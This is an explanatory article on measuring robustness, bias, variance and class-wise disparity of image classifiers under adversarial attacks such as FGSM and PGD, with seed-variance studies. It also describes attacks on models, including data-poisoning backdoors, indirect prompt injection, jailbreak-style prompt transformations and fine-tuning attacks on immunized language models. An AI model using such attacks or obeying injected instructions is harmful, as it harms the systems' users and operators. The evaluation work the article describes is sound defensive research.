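# Tracking bias, variance and instability of AI models in training and testing under adversarial attack

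## What is measured, and what counts as an attack

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct or acceptable outputs when someone tampers with its inputs or training data. Engineers measure it during training and again before release. They also measure accuracy without an attack, how much results change from one training run to the next, and how evenly errors fall across groups. One of these measures can improve while another gets worse, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

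An image-recognition network can become more accurate on unaltered images while losing most of its accuracy under a strong attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every training step altered the photographs with a one-step attack, which takes little computation, to teach the network to resist tampering. Pan saved the network's weights every 100 batches, where a batch is the set of images used for one update of the weights. From one saved copy to the next, accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy on photographs altered by a stronger, ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%. The network still resisted the one-step attack. An engineer who tracked only the usual measures, accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy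 against the training attack, would have concluded that training was going well.

### Bias, variance, disparity and instability

"Bias" has two meanings in work on AI. Statistical bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many models, each trained on a different sample of data. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a systematic distortion, unlike random error, which balances out on average. They add that this statistical sense does not cover all the risks people have in mind when they call an AI system biased. The second meaning, group disparity, covers much of the rest. It is the gap in accuracy or robustness between classes of object or groups of people.

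Variance is the amount by which predictions or test results differ between training samples, random seeds or repeated runs. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) explains that a model with a large statistical bias predicts poorly on average, while one with a large variance makes widely spread predictions. For squared error, the two terms add up to the expected error.

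Suppose a postal service trains five copies of a model to read handwritten digits, each on a fresh sample of envelopes, and every copy reads 95% of the test digits correctly. Right-handed writers wrote four fifths of the digits and left-handed writers wrote the rest. If all five copies misread the same digits, and each gets 99% right for right-handers but 79% for left-handers, there is no variance and little statistical bias across the whole population, but the group disparity is 20 percentage points. If errors instead fall evenly on both groups and each copy misreads a different 5% of the digits, a majority vote of the five copies would be right every time. Most of the error is then variance, with little statistical bias. Any single copy has the same 95% overall accuracy in both cases. A model too simple to tell a 1 from a 7 would make the same mistakes in every copy and for every group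 of writers, which is statistical bias without variance or group disparity.

Training instability is an abrupt or progressive loss of a desired property, such as robustness, during training. It happens within a single run, so measuring only at the end cannot show when the loss began or whether an earlier copy of the model was better. All five postal readers could have trained smoothly. Pan's network was unstable in this sense even though its accuracy on unaltered images was rising.

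### Where variance comes from

Variance has three sources, and each calls for a different experiment.

The training sample is one source of variance. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) treat any dataset as a random draw from a larger population, so the score of a model trained on it is one of many possible scores. Researchers rarely have a second dataset from the same population, so Bouthillier and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew examples from their data at random with replacement, trained on the resulting set and tested on the examples that were not drawn. Repeating this many times gives a spread of scores.

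Another source of variation is the random seed, the number that fixes every arbitrary choice a training program makes, including the network's starting weights, the order of the training examples and any random alterations of the images. Bouthillier and colleagues varied such choices one at a time, with 200 seeds for each, and held everything else constant. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) similarly trained a language model with the same corpus, settings and number of steps and changed only the seed, so any spread in the scores had to come from training. The paper calls this spread "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". If recipe B scores lower than recipe A by less than this spread, the researcher has no grounds for calling B worse.

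Retraining a large language model several times takes a lot of compute, so *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes a single-run substitute alongside the full measurement. The full measurement requires training several models that differ only in their seed, averaging each model's scores over its last few saved copies, and taking the standard deviation of those averages. The substitute is how much the score varies among the last few saved copies of one run. This is a different quantity, because a run can settle at a score that another seed would never have reached.

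The remaining source of variation is repeated runs of one finished model. Most language models choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. *Jais 3* (2026) therefore evaluated a family of Arabic-centred language models by running each model three times on every benchmark, with identical prompts and settings but a new seed each time, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the three scores. The models that graded the answers worked without random choice, which kept them from adding variation of their own.

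An ordinary image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, but its results under attack can vary because many attacks begin at a randomly chosen point. Pan fixed the attack's random seed for one comparison, so that the attack on every saved copy of the network began with the same alterations.

A finite test set adds uncertainty even when the model is fixed. If a model classifies a share $p$ of $n$ independent test items correctly, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 44% accuracy on 1,000 images, this is about 1.6 percentage points. The formula measures how much the score depends on which images are in the test set. It does not include variation between training runs, so the error bar can be narrow even when retraining would not reproduce the score.

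### Training, validation and test data

Developers divide their data into three sets. They set the model's weights using the training data, then choose settings and decide when to stop training using the validation data, which never directly affects the weights. They keep the test data aside for the final estimate of performance. A developer who tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the best validation score has selected partly for luck, so that score will tend to overstate the variant's performance, and a fair estimate requires new examples.

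Pan's protocol split the CIFAR-10 training images into 49,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), it measured accuracy on the validation images under the ten-step attack. At the end, it kept the checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training) for which that accuracy was highest and evaluated it on the full test set.

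The choice of validation measure matters as much as the split. A protocol that picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on unaltered images would have selected the later of Pan's two neighbouring checkpoints, which had lost most of its robustness. Researchers were using attacked images for selection as early as 2014. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noticed that validation error had levelled off on unaltered images but was still changing on attacked ones, and they used the attacked images to decide when to stop training.

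### Threat models and points of attack

A claim that a model is robust has a definite meaning only with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and how many attempts the attacker gets. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making it give wrong outputs, and extracting private information. Robustness measurements mainly concern wrong outputs.

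Researchers grade attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's interior and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders can do, but white-box tests are still useful because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge has passed a harder test. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the specific defence in use.

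Attackers can intervene at several points in the life of a model:

- **Training data.** In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. One possible result is a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker then needs some control over the training data and also over the inputs the finished model will receive.
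- **Inputs to a classifier.** Here the model is already trained, and the attacker alters what it sees. The altered input is an adversarial example if the change, usually slight, makes the model get it wrong. The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows.
- **Prompts to a language model.** The attacker may type the hostile request directly, often in a disguised form, or may plant instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read. NIST's names for these are direct prompting and indirect prompt injection.

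Pan's ten-step test fits this scheme. The attacker wants any wrong label, has access to the network's weights, and may shift each colour value by at most 8/255 of its full range. That is eight levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change a person would hardly notice.

Text has no equally natural ε, because words are discrete and changing one can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) instead build a threat model for prompts from the criteria by which a response counts as undesirable, the range of harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, meaning the resources, information and constraints that apply. One such condition is whether the attacker develops the prompts against the target system or develops them against a different model and then transfers them. The paper treats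 an attack on a language model as a transformation of a basic harmful request, such as adding a phrase at the end or encoding the request in another format.

### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that the program attacks afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

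$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

$x$ is an input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\delta$ the alteration, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The condition under "max" limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. The expression inside the brackets represents an attacker who looks for the permitted alteration that gives the highest loss at the current weights. The trainer, represented by the minimisation outside, looks for weights that make the average of those highest losses as low as possible. In practice the average runs over the training examples.

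This objective is appealing because it covers every permitted alteration. If the worst loss within ε is small enough for every input, no attack inside the threat model can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training programs use the loss found by a particular attack instead. That loss can't exceed the true maximum, and a weak attack underestimates it. In Pan's run, the loss under the one-step attack had stopped being a useful estimate of the loss under a stronger attack.

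### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Pan used for training. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it with this formula:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM discards the gradient's magnitude and moves every value by ε in that direction.

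Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, moving each input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with ε = 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01 the shift is about 0.96, although each value contributes only about 0.0003 on average. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this single step is the worst possible attack of its size. For a deep network, the attack relies on the loss being roughly linear throughout the permitted region, and it can fail where the loss curves.

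Projected gradient descent (PGD) relaxes that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the limit. The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the permitted region and may repeat the search from several starts. PGD-10, the stronger attack in Pan's experiment, takes ten steps. Yu and colleagues also used ten steps and set each to a quarter of ε, so that the search could get from the original image to the limit and have steps left to move along it.

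Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network for every image in every batch, so training against PGD-10 takes far more computation than ordinary training, which is why engineers train against FGSM at all. Mądry and colleagues conjectured, with experimental support, that PGD is the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone, but they did not rule out rarer, more damaging alterations that the search would miss.

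### Scores with and without an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Reports of robust accuracy have to include the attack's ε and number of steps, because a model with 44% robust accuracy under PGD-10 may well score lower against an attack with more steps. Robust accuracy under any single attack is thus an upper bound on the share of inputs that are safe from all permitted alterations. Some papers instead report standard error and robust error, which are each 100% minus the corresponding accuracy.

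The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved within a stated number of attempts. A misread digit can be checked against a label, but a judge has to decide whether a chatbot's reply amounts to dangerous help. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches the reply for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge's verdict from the criteria it is supposed to apply, because a judge can be strict, lenient or mistaken.

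The definition should include the number of attempts, because more attempts make at least one success more likely. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker against the same model would succeed 5% of the time with one attempt and at least once about 64% of the time with twenty.

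## Splitting test error into bias and variance under attack

The bias-variance decomposition separates a model's remaining errors into those that would return in every retrained copy and those that belong to one training run. Robust accuracy doesn't separate them, because it measures only whether the model's answer is right, while the decomposition also uses the probabilities the model assigns. In this section, "bias" means statistical bias.

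### Deriving the decomposition

Let $f_T(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ from a model trained on the sample $T$. Let $y$ be the true value and $\bar f(x)$ the average of $f_T(x)$ over many training samples. The error of one model has two parts, $y - f_T = (y - \bar f) + (\bar f - f_T)$. Squaring both sides and averaging over training samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}_T (y-f_T)^2 = (y-\bar f)^2 + \mathbb{E}_T (f_T-\bar f)^2 + 2\,(y-\bar f)\,\mathbb{E}_T(\bar f-f_T)$$

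The last term is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A classifier outputs one probability per class, so $y$ becomes a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and we sum the squares over the classes. Averaging over the test inputs gives one number for the squared bias and one for the variance. Wrong labels in the test set inflate the bias term, because even a good average prediction is far from a wrong label.

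Suppose four copies of a spam filter, each trained on a different sample of mail, estimate the probability that a message is spam. The message is spam, so the true value is 1. A spammer then rewords the message for each copy, choosing the wording that best fools that copy.

| | Four predictions | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
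| Reworded message | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4225 | 0.0125 | 0.435 |

The error roughly doubles while the variance falls to a quarter of its former value. The attack has pushed all four copies towards the same wrong answer, so agreement between models is not evidence that they are safe.

### Estimating the two terms from one dataset

The formula averages over many training samples, and developers usually have only one. Yu and colleagues therefore cut the training set into two halves with no images in common, train a network on each half, and compare the two networks' predictions on the same test images. If the networks output $f_1$ and $f_2$ for an image, the variance estimate is

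$$\widehat{\text{Var}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_1 - f_2 \rVert^2$$

The factor of one half is needed because the squared difference between two independent predictions is, on average, twice their variance. Subtracting the variance estimate from the average squared error of the two networks gives the bias.

The estimate is rough for a single input. If the two networks were the spam filters that predicted 0.9 and 0.5, the estimated variance would be 0.08, the average error 0.13 and the estimated squared bias 0.05. The four filters together have a variance of 0.05 and a squared bias of 0.16. Averaging over thousands of test images and several new splits makes the estimate much steadier.

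The method takes a lot of computation because each split needs two complete training runs. Five splits would need ten, and in adversarial training every run also includes attacking each batch. Each network is also trained on only half of the data, which is 25,000 images for CIFAR-10, so the estimate describes a model that would usually do worse than one trained on all of it. Unless both runs use the same seed, the difference between the networks also includes some variation from the seed.

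### The decomposition on attacked inputs

The same algebra works under attack if each model faces the perturbation that does it the most damage. Yu and colleagues write this perturbation as $\delta_T$, because it depends on the model and so on the training sample, and define

$$\text{adversarial bias} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\lVert y - \mathbb{E}_T f_T(x+\delta_T)\rVert^2, \qquad \text{adversarial variance} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\text{Var}_T\big[f_T(x+\delta_T)\big]$$

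The attacked prediction $f_T(x+\delta_T)$ varies with the training sample, just as a clean prediction does, so the bias and variance terms sum to the expected squared error under attack. Yu and colleagues searched for each $\delta_T$ with a 20-step PGD attack, so their terms sum to the error under that attack, which may not be the worst case.

An evaluator could save computation by altering the test images once and testing every model on the same altered images. The decomposition still holds, but it now describes the error on those images. This error cannot exceed the average error when each model is tested on its own worst perturbation, and it may be far lower.

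Suppose four models each give the correct class a probability of 0.9, and an attack designed for any one of them lowers that model's probability to 0.2. If each model is tested on the attack designed for it, the squared error is 0.64 and the variance is zero. Now suppose all four are tested on the attack designed for the first model, and it doesn't affect the other three. The predictions are 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so the squared error is only about 0.17, and more than half of it is variance. This second test measures how well an attack transfers from one model to others, and provides little evidence about whether the other three models can resist attacks designed for them.

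*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) treats the poor transfer of attacks between models as a defence. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform a task almost equally well. An institution that detects an attack could switch to another model in the set that fails on different inputs, or rotate predictions among several, without retraining. This stops an attacker who reuses altered inputs. An attacker with access to the replacement model can search for perturbations that work on it, so the relevant measure is then that model's error under its own worst perturbation.

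### What adversarial training does to bias and variance

Most of Yu and colleagues' measurements are of clean error. They trained networks against PGD-10 and then tested them on unaltered images. They used three datasets and a different network for each:

- CIFAR-10, with a wide 28-layer network and ε from 0 to 20/255.
- CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network and ε from 0 to 16/255.
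- ImageNet10, ten classes from the large photograph collection ImageNet, with another 18-layer network and the same range of ε.

Adversarial training could plausibly have lowered or raised variance. It restricts what a network can learn, which should raise bias and lower variance. But it also forces the boundary between predicted classes to bend around every attacked training image, and a more jagged boundary should depend more on which images are in the sample, which would raise variance.

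The results fit neither prediction. Bias rose steadily with ε and made up most of the error on all three datasets. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the smallest ε at which the training error under attack exceeded 2%. Yu and colleagues call this ε the robust interpolation threshold. Above it, the task is so hard that the network can no longer correctly classify nearly every attacked training image. The same pattern appeared when they limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change in each pixel, and when they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers train on.

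Researchers had already found a similar peak in ordinary training when they varied the width of the network instead of ε. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger ε acts like a smaller network, because both make the training data harder to fit. They find the large bias more puzzling, because a network with almost no training error usually has low bias and high variance. These networks had high bias even at values of ε where they fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly. They conclude that adversarial training imposes a strong implicit regularisation, meaning that it favours certain solutions even though no term in the training objective was written to do so.

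Yu and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 networks, with a separate perturbation for each network. Under weak test attacks, bias still rose with the ε used in training. Under strong attacks, both bias and variance fell as the training ε grew. Bias was larger than variance at every attack strength. A developer who decomposes only the error on clean images can therefore see bias rise with the training ε and miss that it falls under strong attacks.

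### Effects of common changes to training

Yu and colleagues used the decomposition to examine four common ways of improving adversarial training. The table gives their results for clean error on CIFAR-10. They used ε = 8/255 for every method except early stopping.

| Change to training | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at epoch 100 instead of 200 | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Using a wider network | Little improvement beyond a certain width | Reports conflict |
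| Adding unlabelled images | Lower | Lower |
| Starting from an adversarially pre-trained network | Lower | Smaller effect |

Early stopping lowered the total error when ε was small, entirely by reducing variance. Variance was already smaller than bias, so reducing it further could lower the error only slightly.

The evidence on network width is less clear. Yu and colleagues say in their introduction that wider networks have lower variance but not lower bias. In their appendix, they report that bias falls steadily with width, while variance rises until the network is four times the basic width and then stays about level. The two accounts of variance conflict, so the experiment is a weak basis for choosing a wider network to reduce it.

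Extra unlabelled images and pre-training are the most promising of the four because they reduce the larger term. They had similar effects under attack, where pre-training mainly lowered bias and unlabelled images lowered both bias and variance.

### Explanations that the variance curve rules out

Splitting test error into bias and variance gives two curves to check a theory of adversarial training against, instead of one. Yu and colleagues used both to test a common picture of adversarial training. In this picture, training examples are points on a plane, each surrounded by a small box that contains every permitted perturbation. The classifier's boundary must separate the two classes without cutting through any box. Larger boxes make the boundary more jagged, which is supposed to explain why adversarially trained models make more errors on clean data.

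They built this situation with 20 training points in two dimensions and trained a small network on it. Bias rose with ε, as it does for photographs. Variance also rose but never fell, because different samples of points produced very different jagged lines. In a 20-dimensional version of the task, variance rose and then fell, as it had for photographs. The two-dimensional task therefore misses part of what happens with photographs, which have thousands of dimensions.

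Another experiment replaced the attack with random noise. Adding fresh noise to every batch reproduced the peak in variance. With noise added once before training and left unchanged, variance kept rising instead. So the peak doesn't require an attacker that searches for the worst perturbation, though it does seem to require perturbations that vary during training.

The peak in variance doesn't require a deep network either. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, showed the same peak on artificial data with 100 dimensions. Its bias dipped slightly at small ε before rising, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the data. These experiments narrow down the possible causes of the peak, but they don't explain why bias is so large in deep networks.

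### Standard error and susceptibility

Another way of splitting robust error needs only one trained model. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, relate it to the standard error on clean inputs and to susceptibility, the share of inputs for which an attack can change the model's prediction:

$$\text{robust error} \le \text{standard error} + \text{susceptibility}$$

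The right-hand side is an upper limit because it counts a picture twice if the model already misclassifies it and an attack can change the model's answer. Susceptibility is unrelated to variance, since it compares one model's answers before and after an attack, while variance compares the answers of different models.

Clarysse and colleagues used this split to explain a surprising result: with few training examples, adversarial training can make a model less robust than ordinary training does. They trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker could cover any 2 × 2 block of pixels with black. For a 34-layer network, the results were:

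| Training | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44% | 50% | 64% |
| Adversarial | 52% | 40% | 66% |

Adversarial training made the network less susceptible to attack, as intended. The attack added 14 percentage points to its error, compared with 20 points after ordinary training. But its error without the attack was 8 points higher, so its error under attack (robust error) was still 2 points higher. Robust error also rose by 5 to 8 points in the other three networks tested.

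The same thing happened on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The attacker could brighten or darken the bird but not the background. With only 20 training images, robust error averaged 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. Both used early stopping, which selects the network from the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out images, so training for too long doesn't fully explain the difference. Adversarial training helped with around 200 images or more. For a different attack, which blurred the bird as if it were moving, 50 images were enough.

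Clarysse and colleagues also prove that this happens in a simple linear case. One coordinate of each input carries the class, with a value of $+r/2$ or $-r/2$, and the rest are random noise. There are more noise coordinates than training examples, and the attacker can change only the informative coordinate, by less than $r/2$. Training continues until the classifier separates the training examples with the widest possible margin. Its robust error is then

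$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}{\tilde\varphi}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\tilde\varphi$ is a positive quantity that depends on the sample, the noise and the strength of the test attack but not on $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. The error therefore rises with the training perturbation and approaches 50%, the same as guessing, as $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ nears $r/2$. The training attack weakens the one informative coordinate. The classifier can still separate so few training examples by relying on chance patterns in the noise, but those patterns don't recur in new data.

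The result covers only small datasets and what Clarysse and colleagues call directed attacks, which remove information about the object, for example by covering, blurring or darkening it. It doesn't overturn the usual finding that adversarial training improves resistance to tiny changes spread over a whole image. But a developer with a few hundred photographs who is worried about stickers or poor lighting should also train an ordinary model and compare the two models' robust errors before choosing.

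### Models that differ only in their seed

The variation between seeds is often tiny on clean test data, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can be much larger on unusual inputs. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

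In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and changed only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Other kinds of damage produced less spread, with standard deviations of 0.8 points for reduced contrast and 0.3 for changed brightness. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones.

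The copies had almost the same overall accuracy on the ordinary test images, but on average two copies gave different answers for 16% of those images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%.

These tests applied the same pixelation to every copy, and no attacker had optimised it to cause errors. They therefore come closer to measuring error under a shared perturbation than robust error, and they can't show how much the copies would differ if each faced its own worst perturbation.

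*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to reduce disagreement between equally accurate models. The first corrects training labels that none of the good models can predict. The second uses validation data to find and repair biased predictions near a given input, and the third reconciles pairs of models that disagree near that input. The methods reduced disagreement on several datasets while accuracy stayed competitive. This helps when two applicants with the same record should get the same decision, but the spam filters show that closer agreement doesn't imply resistance to attack.

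### Seed variance in measured robustness

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measured certified robustness, the share of test inputs for which a program can prove that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer. Ten small networks were trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, each with a different seed. Every network reached at least 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Some networks had proofs for most inputs and others for very few, even though their accuracy was nearly the same.

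Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that classified images of the surface of Mars by whether they contained frost. The standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. Most of these figures are weak evidence that the networks differed in robustness, because the program checked only 100 images per network. Even if all ten networks were equally robust overall, chance differences in which images each one passed could produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. Chance is less likely to explain the 11.8 points at the largest ε, and it can't explain the MNIST result.

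A developer might respond by training ten networks with different seeds and keeping the most robust one. To test whether the networks that score well on some inputs also score well on others, Le and Cao split the 100 test inputs into two halves and correlated the networks' scores on each. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so the best network on one half was likely to be among the best on the other. For the Mars images it fell as low as 0.31. They also object to the practice in principle, because it amounts to tuning the seed on the test results.

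Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers that claimed improvements in certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper was between about 2 and 10 percentage points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. Le and Cao argue that gains of this size are unconvincing when changing the seed can have a larger effect. The comparison is suggestive, but their networks had only four layers and no adversarial training, and methods designed to improve certified robustness may vary less from seed to seed. The verification program also stopped after five minutes per input, so it may have failed to prove robustness even where no successful attack exists. Some of the spread between seeds may therefore come from differences in how easy the networks are to verify.

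Adversarially trained networks can be much more consistent under an actual attack. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tested four training methods against sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels but can change them a lot. Over three seeds, the methods' average robust accuracy ranged from 61.2% to 65.5%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points. But three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. If scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.7 points is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 4.4.

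*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) also found fairly consistent results across seeds. It compared five seeds each for ordinary and robust MNIST networks and measured how large a perturbation had to be to change the network's answer. For a given image, this size varied less between seeds than between images within one network. That supports using a single seed to study which images are easy to attack. It doesn't show whether two training methods with similar average robustness differ by more than their seeds do, because the variation between images is so large that even a sizeable seed effect could look small in comparison.

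Seeds can also change the ranking of defences for language models. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two methods meant to keep a model from becoming harmful when an attacker who has its weights trains it further. The main comparison used one seed, and the test was repeated with two more where RepNoise had come out ahead. The harmful score measures how harmful the model's answers are after the attack, so lower is better.

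| Attacker's training | Method | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

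RepNoise beat BECON with the first seed in both tests and lost with the other two. In the 20-epoch test, averaging over the three seeds reverses the published ranking. In the other test, RepNoise still has a slightly better average, but only because its first score was so low. A developer who can train only one copy would take a much larger risk with RepNoise, whose scores in that test ranged from about 10 to 46, than with BECON, whose scores stayed between 32 and 35.

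## Unequal robustness across classes and groups of people

A model with a robust accuracy of 50% may resist half of the attacks on every kind of input, or it may resist most attacks on some kinds and almost none on others. In the second case, an attacker who can choose the target will pick the weakest one, so the average overstates the protection. Evaluators can measure this group disparity by splitting the results of an attack by class or by group of people.

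### Measuring robustness class by class

Per-class robust accuracy is the share of a class's test images that the model classifies correctly under a stated attack. For class $k$, with $n_k$ test images and a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each image $x_i$, it is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 otherwise. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest $A_k$, the best-to-worst gap is the highest $A_k$ minus the lowest, and the spread is the standard deviation of the $A_k$.

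Suppose two models identify what is in front of a car, and an evaluator attacks both with the same number of images from each class.

| | Cars | Lorries | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Average | Worst class | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 4 points | 1.4 points |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 70 points | 27.4 points |

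The average can be even more misleading if the test images have the same mix as real traffic. If 60% of the images show cars, 30% lorries, 9% cyclists and 1% pedestrians, the overall robust accuracy is about 51% for model A and 73% for model B. Model B looks much safer, although it misreads nine out of ten attacked images of pedestrians.

The gap depends on only two classes, while the spread reflects all of them, but both can mislead when reported alone. A model with 10% accuracy on every class has a gap and a spread of zero, so evaluators should also report worst-class accuracy.

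### Gaps in adversarially trained networks

Research on this problem in image classifiers dates from about 2021. According to *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), Benz and colleagues (2021) first documented it, finding differences in robust accuracy of more than 30 percentage points between classes. Xu and colleagues (2021) then formalised it as "robust fairness".

More recent networks show larger gaps. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 against a 10-step PGD attack and tested it against a 20-step one. Robust accuracy was 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats, a gap of 50.7 points. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the gap.

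Zhi and colleagues attribute the gap to similarity between classes. The attacked network mostly confused cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another. An ordinarily trained network also represented cats as close to other animals and far from cars and lorries, so a small perturbation is more likely to push a cat into the wrong class. Adversarial training minimises the average loss, which the network can reduce by improving on the easier classes.

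Better training methods raise accuracy on the worst class without bringing it much closer to the average. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, Zhi and colleagues' basic network averaged 47.0% accuracy and scored 18.8% on its worst class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger network that other researchers had trained with a million extra generated images. It averaged 61.0% and scored 33.8% on its worst class. The worst class was about 28 points below the average in the first network and 27 points below in the second.

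*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training widened the differences between classes in both accuracy and robustness. Under a strong attack, an ordinarily trained network usually misclassifies nearly every image, so its robustness differs little between classes. Adversarial training can therefore widen the robustness gap and still leave the worst class better protected than before.

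### Protecting the weakest class

Researchers have tried four main ways of raising worst-class accuracy. All of them change the training objective or the training attack.

Reweighting gives some classes more influence on training. If $R_k$ is the average loss of class $k$ under attack, the trainer minimises $\sum_k w_k R_k$ instead of the plain average, with weights $w_k$ that add up to 1. Xu and colleagues' method, FRL, sets limits on the disparity between classes. According to *FERD* (2025), FRL adjusts the weights and the decision margins when a class exceeds these limits.

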